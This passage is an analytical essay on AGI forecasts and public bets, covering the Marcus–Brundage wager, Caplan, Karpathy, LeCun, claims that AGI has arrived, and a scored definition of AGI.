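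Marcus did not move the goalposts by setting a harder test, because Brundage agreed to it and AI hadn't passed the old one. But the 2022 prediction still counts. If a single system can do three of the first five tasks in 2029, that prediction will have been wrong even if Marcus has won the bet with Brundage. Forecasters on Metaculus thought this combination likely. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gives Marcus an 83% chance of winning, while a related question gives a 96% chance that AI will do at least three of the 2022 tasks before 2030. The 2022 list's later deadline explains part of the difference, and its easier tasks probably explain much of the rest.

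He has also changed some of the wording. In June 2024 he added a requirement to the 2022 offer that one system do all three tasks. This made the test harder, though he marked the change and the word "general" had arguably implied it. Marcus and Brundage later made the mathematical task easier after a mathematician raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that build on results already in the libraries of computer-checked mathematics, with at most a limited amount of extra reading.

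### How close AI has come to eight of the ten

The evidence is strongest for the mathematical task. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to put its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, into checkable form. In November, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

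Under the bet, a system still has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on every one. If it gets each paper right 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right is 36% (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99% per paper, the chance is 82%.

The coding task is just as strict. A programmer who averages one bug per 10,000 lines would finish a program of that length without bugs only about 37% of the time. If the judges read "bug-free" literally, most professional programmers would fail too. They could instead accept a program that works as well as good commercial software, in which case AI may already qualify.

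For video games, the best evidence is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, but those games take minutes and most commercial games take many hours. In July, two months before Astra came out, a test based on a complex board game suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions for the year, gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of December.

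The discovery task is likely to cause the most argument. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, after an average of about three hours of computing on each. But mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and solving a problem that somebody else posed may not shift a paradigm. Human involvement matters too, since Mowshowitz credits the Riemann proof jointly to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. In *AI #191*, he reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2027, a share he thought far too low.

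Marcus has kept to the list of ten tasks and has not dismissed them as unimportant. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025, which could have proved him wrong early. On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Three days later he conceded that Astra might meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

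In his September count, he applied a stricter rule than the bet's. Under the bet, the judges must decide whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. Lawyers who file briefs with invented cases have usually relied on a chatbot without checking its output. A team with that budget could build a system that looks up every citation in a legal database, so the task may be feasible even though careless lawyers keep failing at it.

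Marcus was also too quick to claim credit for Astra's success. He has argued for years that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and when ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote compact symbolic notes about each game, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating". But in the same post he complained that outsiders didn't know how the system worked. If an unaided neural network learned to write those notes, Astra counts against his view that the field must rely less on such networks. He also expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify, and that fits the autumn's results in mathematics well.

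### Caplan, Karpathy and LeCun

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a much simpler bet. ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm in January 2023, and he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out in March, and Caplan gave its answers to the same midterm an A. Some readers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers on his blog, so he gave it a newer exam, and it got another A. Almost six years before the deadline, he acknowledged that he would probably lose.

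Caplan marked the exams himself, which would normally be a flaw in a bet, but here he lost by giving a high grade. The result was clear because he had chosen something he knew how to measure, but it was narrow, since passing economics exams is a small part of what an economist does.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, defined AGI as AI that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he called leaving out physical work a major concession. He made no bet, but in October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, because AI agents couldn't remember what people taught them or use a computer reliably. He also said coding agents had been little help with his latest project because they kept misunderstanding its unusual code.

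Within three months he had changed his mind about coding. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and in January 2026 that he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. He didn't give a new date for AGI in either post.

He didn't have to give one, because writing code is only one of the tasks his definition covers. But the failure of coding agents was part of his case for a ten-year timeline. If their failure in October was evidence for a late date, then by conservation of expected evidence, their success in December must be evidence for an earlier one. He never said how much of the ten years he attributed to coding, so it isn't clear how much earlier the date should be.

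Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world works from video and other senses, and he left Meta to found a company that builds such systems. He often supports this view with a short calculation. If a model has a chance e of going wrong with each word it produces, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is:

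(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per word, a 1,000-word answer stays correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never does. This calculation is right if errors are independent and a model can't recover from them. The second assumption is weaker for models such as o3, which often detect a mistake and backtrack, and which tend to do better on hard problems when they write more.

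LeCun also made a prediction that failed. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Chatbots soon gave the right answer when asked about this example. His defenders can say that the chatbots repeat patterns in words without understanding tables, or that they had read discussions of the example. Either could be true, but his prediction should still be scored because it was about what such a model would be unable to learn.

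His main position hasn't changed. In September 2026, NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* reported that he called the idea of scaling today's language models into AGI nonsense. He objects to a method, so he has no missed date to explain. But this also makes his claim hard to score, particularly since companies now combine language models with images, tools and long periods of reasoning. If such a system matched people at most cognitive work, he could say that it was no longer just a language model.

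### The claim that AGI is already here

Enthusiasts face the opposite charge, that they loosen the definition until existing systems meet it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, told Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, and Huang said the company didn't have to last. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. In September he announced that AGI had arrived with Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang no longer mentioned the billion-dollar company, and quotes an analyst who called such a company hypothetical.

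Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring that AI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He expected that within a couple of years it would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In September he said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. That score is impressive but well short of showing that it can do almost any task, so either he had adopted a looser standard by September or he was relying on evidence the test doesn't capture. AGI Society points out that neither he nor Huang named a definition or a test.

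In February 2026, *Nature* published a more careful version of the claim. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that current systems already have human-level general intelligence. They said we shouldn't require machines to be perfect, expert in everything or human-like in their thinking, because people make mistakes and have limited expertise, and an alien could be intelligent without thinking as we do. Their evidence included the Turing test results and AI's expert-level work in many subjects.

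Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accusing them of redefining the term. They wrote that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that companies can train their systems for benchmarks. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also described an experiment in which language models and people often agreed about how reliable a news source was but used different criteria. The models tended to stay confident when the evidence was thin, whereas people became less confident.

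Their point about unfamiliar situations is the strongest, and it is testable. A system that does well on exams but badly in slightly different real cases isn't general in the original sense. Their argument about inner workings is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that behaving like a person gives no insight into whether a machine has the core components of general intelligence. But the definition they cite, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent's ability to achieve goals, which is a matter of behaviour. Gary Marcus has also agreed with Brundage that doing eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, and since all ten are things a machine does, this contradicts the claim that behaviour shows nothing.

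Chen's side also has to account for past forecasts. If today's systems have AGI because they do roughly what an educated person can do in conversation, then someone who forecast in 2020 that AGI was decades away may have been wrong without noticing. That is fair if the forecaster had that kind of AI in mind. But most of the forecasts in the previous sections were for AI that could take over nearly all cognitive work, and the *Nature* essay doesn't settle any of those, even if it is right about its own definition.

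### An attempt to fix the definition

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and more than thirty co-authors tried to end the argument with *A Definition of AGI*. They defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Psychologists divide human intelligence into broad abilities, and the authors turned that scheme into ten abilities worth 10 points each, with tests for each one:

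| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Unlike a single date for AGI, the table shows where progress occurred. GPT-5 improved on seven abilities but made no progress on storing long-term memories, the weakness Karpathy complained about the same month.

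Critics have objected mainly to the equal weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose them to reward breadth, but nobody knows whether hearing matters as much as reasoning. Leaving out the storing of memories would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 63%, and giving it 30% of the total would lower GPT-5 to 44%. Adding the scores also lets one ability make up for another. A system with full marks on everything else would reach 90% even if it forgot every conversation, and it would be useless in most jobs. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned about this problem. The researcher Fares Fourati proposed replacing the average with one that penalises gaps. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which gives GPT-5 zero because it scored zero on storing memories.

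None of this undermines the full score, because a system with 100 points has no gaps under any weights. The weights matter only for estimating how far away AGI is.

Marcus co-authored the definition and also made the bet, so he has signed two different standards. Roytburg presents the bet's ten tasks as a way to make the "well-educated adult" concrete, but the bet came ten months before the definition, and its terms describe four of the tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. An AI could therefore meet the definition but fall short of the bet's standard. Brundage would then lose his $20,000, and Marcus would have to accept that AGI had arrived even though he had won the bet.

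### What a bet can settle

Freddie deBoer, a writer and critic of AI hype, offered Scott Alexander a wager about AI's effects, saying that betting was the only way left to get people to take scepticism seriously (deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*). A bet shows that somebody means what they say. Both sides also have to write down the terms before the result is known, as Marcus and Brundage did, and doing so often exposes what they really disagree about.

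The odds can also reveal beliefs, but not always those of both bettors. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (10 in 11). It makes sense for Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is below that, so Marcus could reasonably accept even if he expected to lose. They added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

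If Brundage loses, the result will therefore be stronger evidence about him than about Marcus. The Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning, so a loss would favour their view over a 91% forecast by about 9 to 1. It would be very weak evidence about whether AGI is possible by 2030 or 2035.

The money is also less important than it looks. Marcus and Brundage have promised to donate their shares whoever wins, so they are betting on who picks the charity. Large offers can be just as uninformative. Musk was offered another bet, on his forecast for the end of 2025, and Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor had raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't respond, but that doesn't show he doubted his forecast, since even $10 million is a trivial amount to him.

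*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between two Effective Altruism Forum participants, Remmelt and Marcus (this is a different Marcus). Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning and Marcus gave him 4%, so readers can score both forecasts. But Marcus thought that if he lost, it would mostly be through something like fraud at one of the companies whose revenue they had chosen as a measure, in which case the result would be weak evidence about AI.

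Investors make far larger bets in financial markets. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that expectations of AGI should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who expected 10% growth would push them to around 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres. He also cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major AI releases. Halperin takes this to mean that the releases disappointed investors. But these bets are on growth, and a machine could match a well-educated adult for years before the growth figures reflected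 it.
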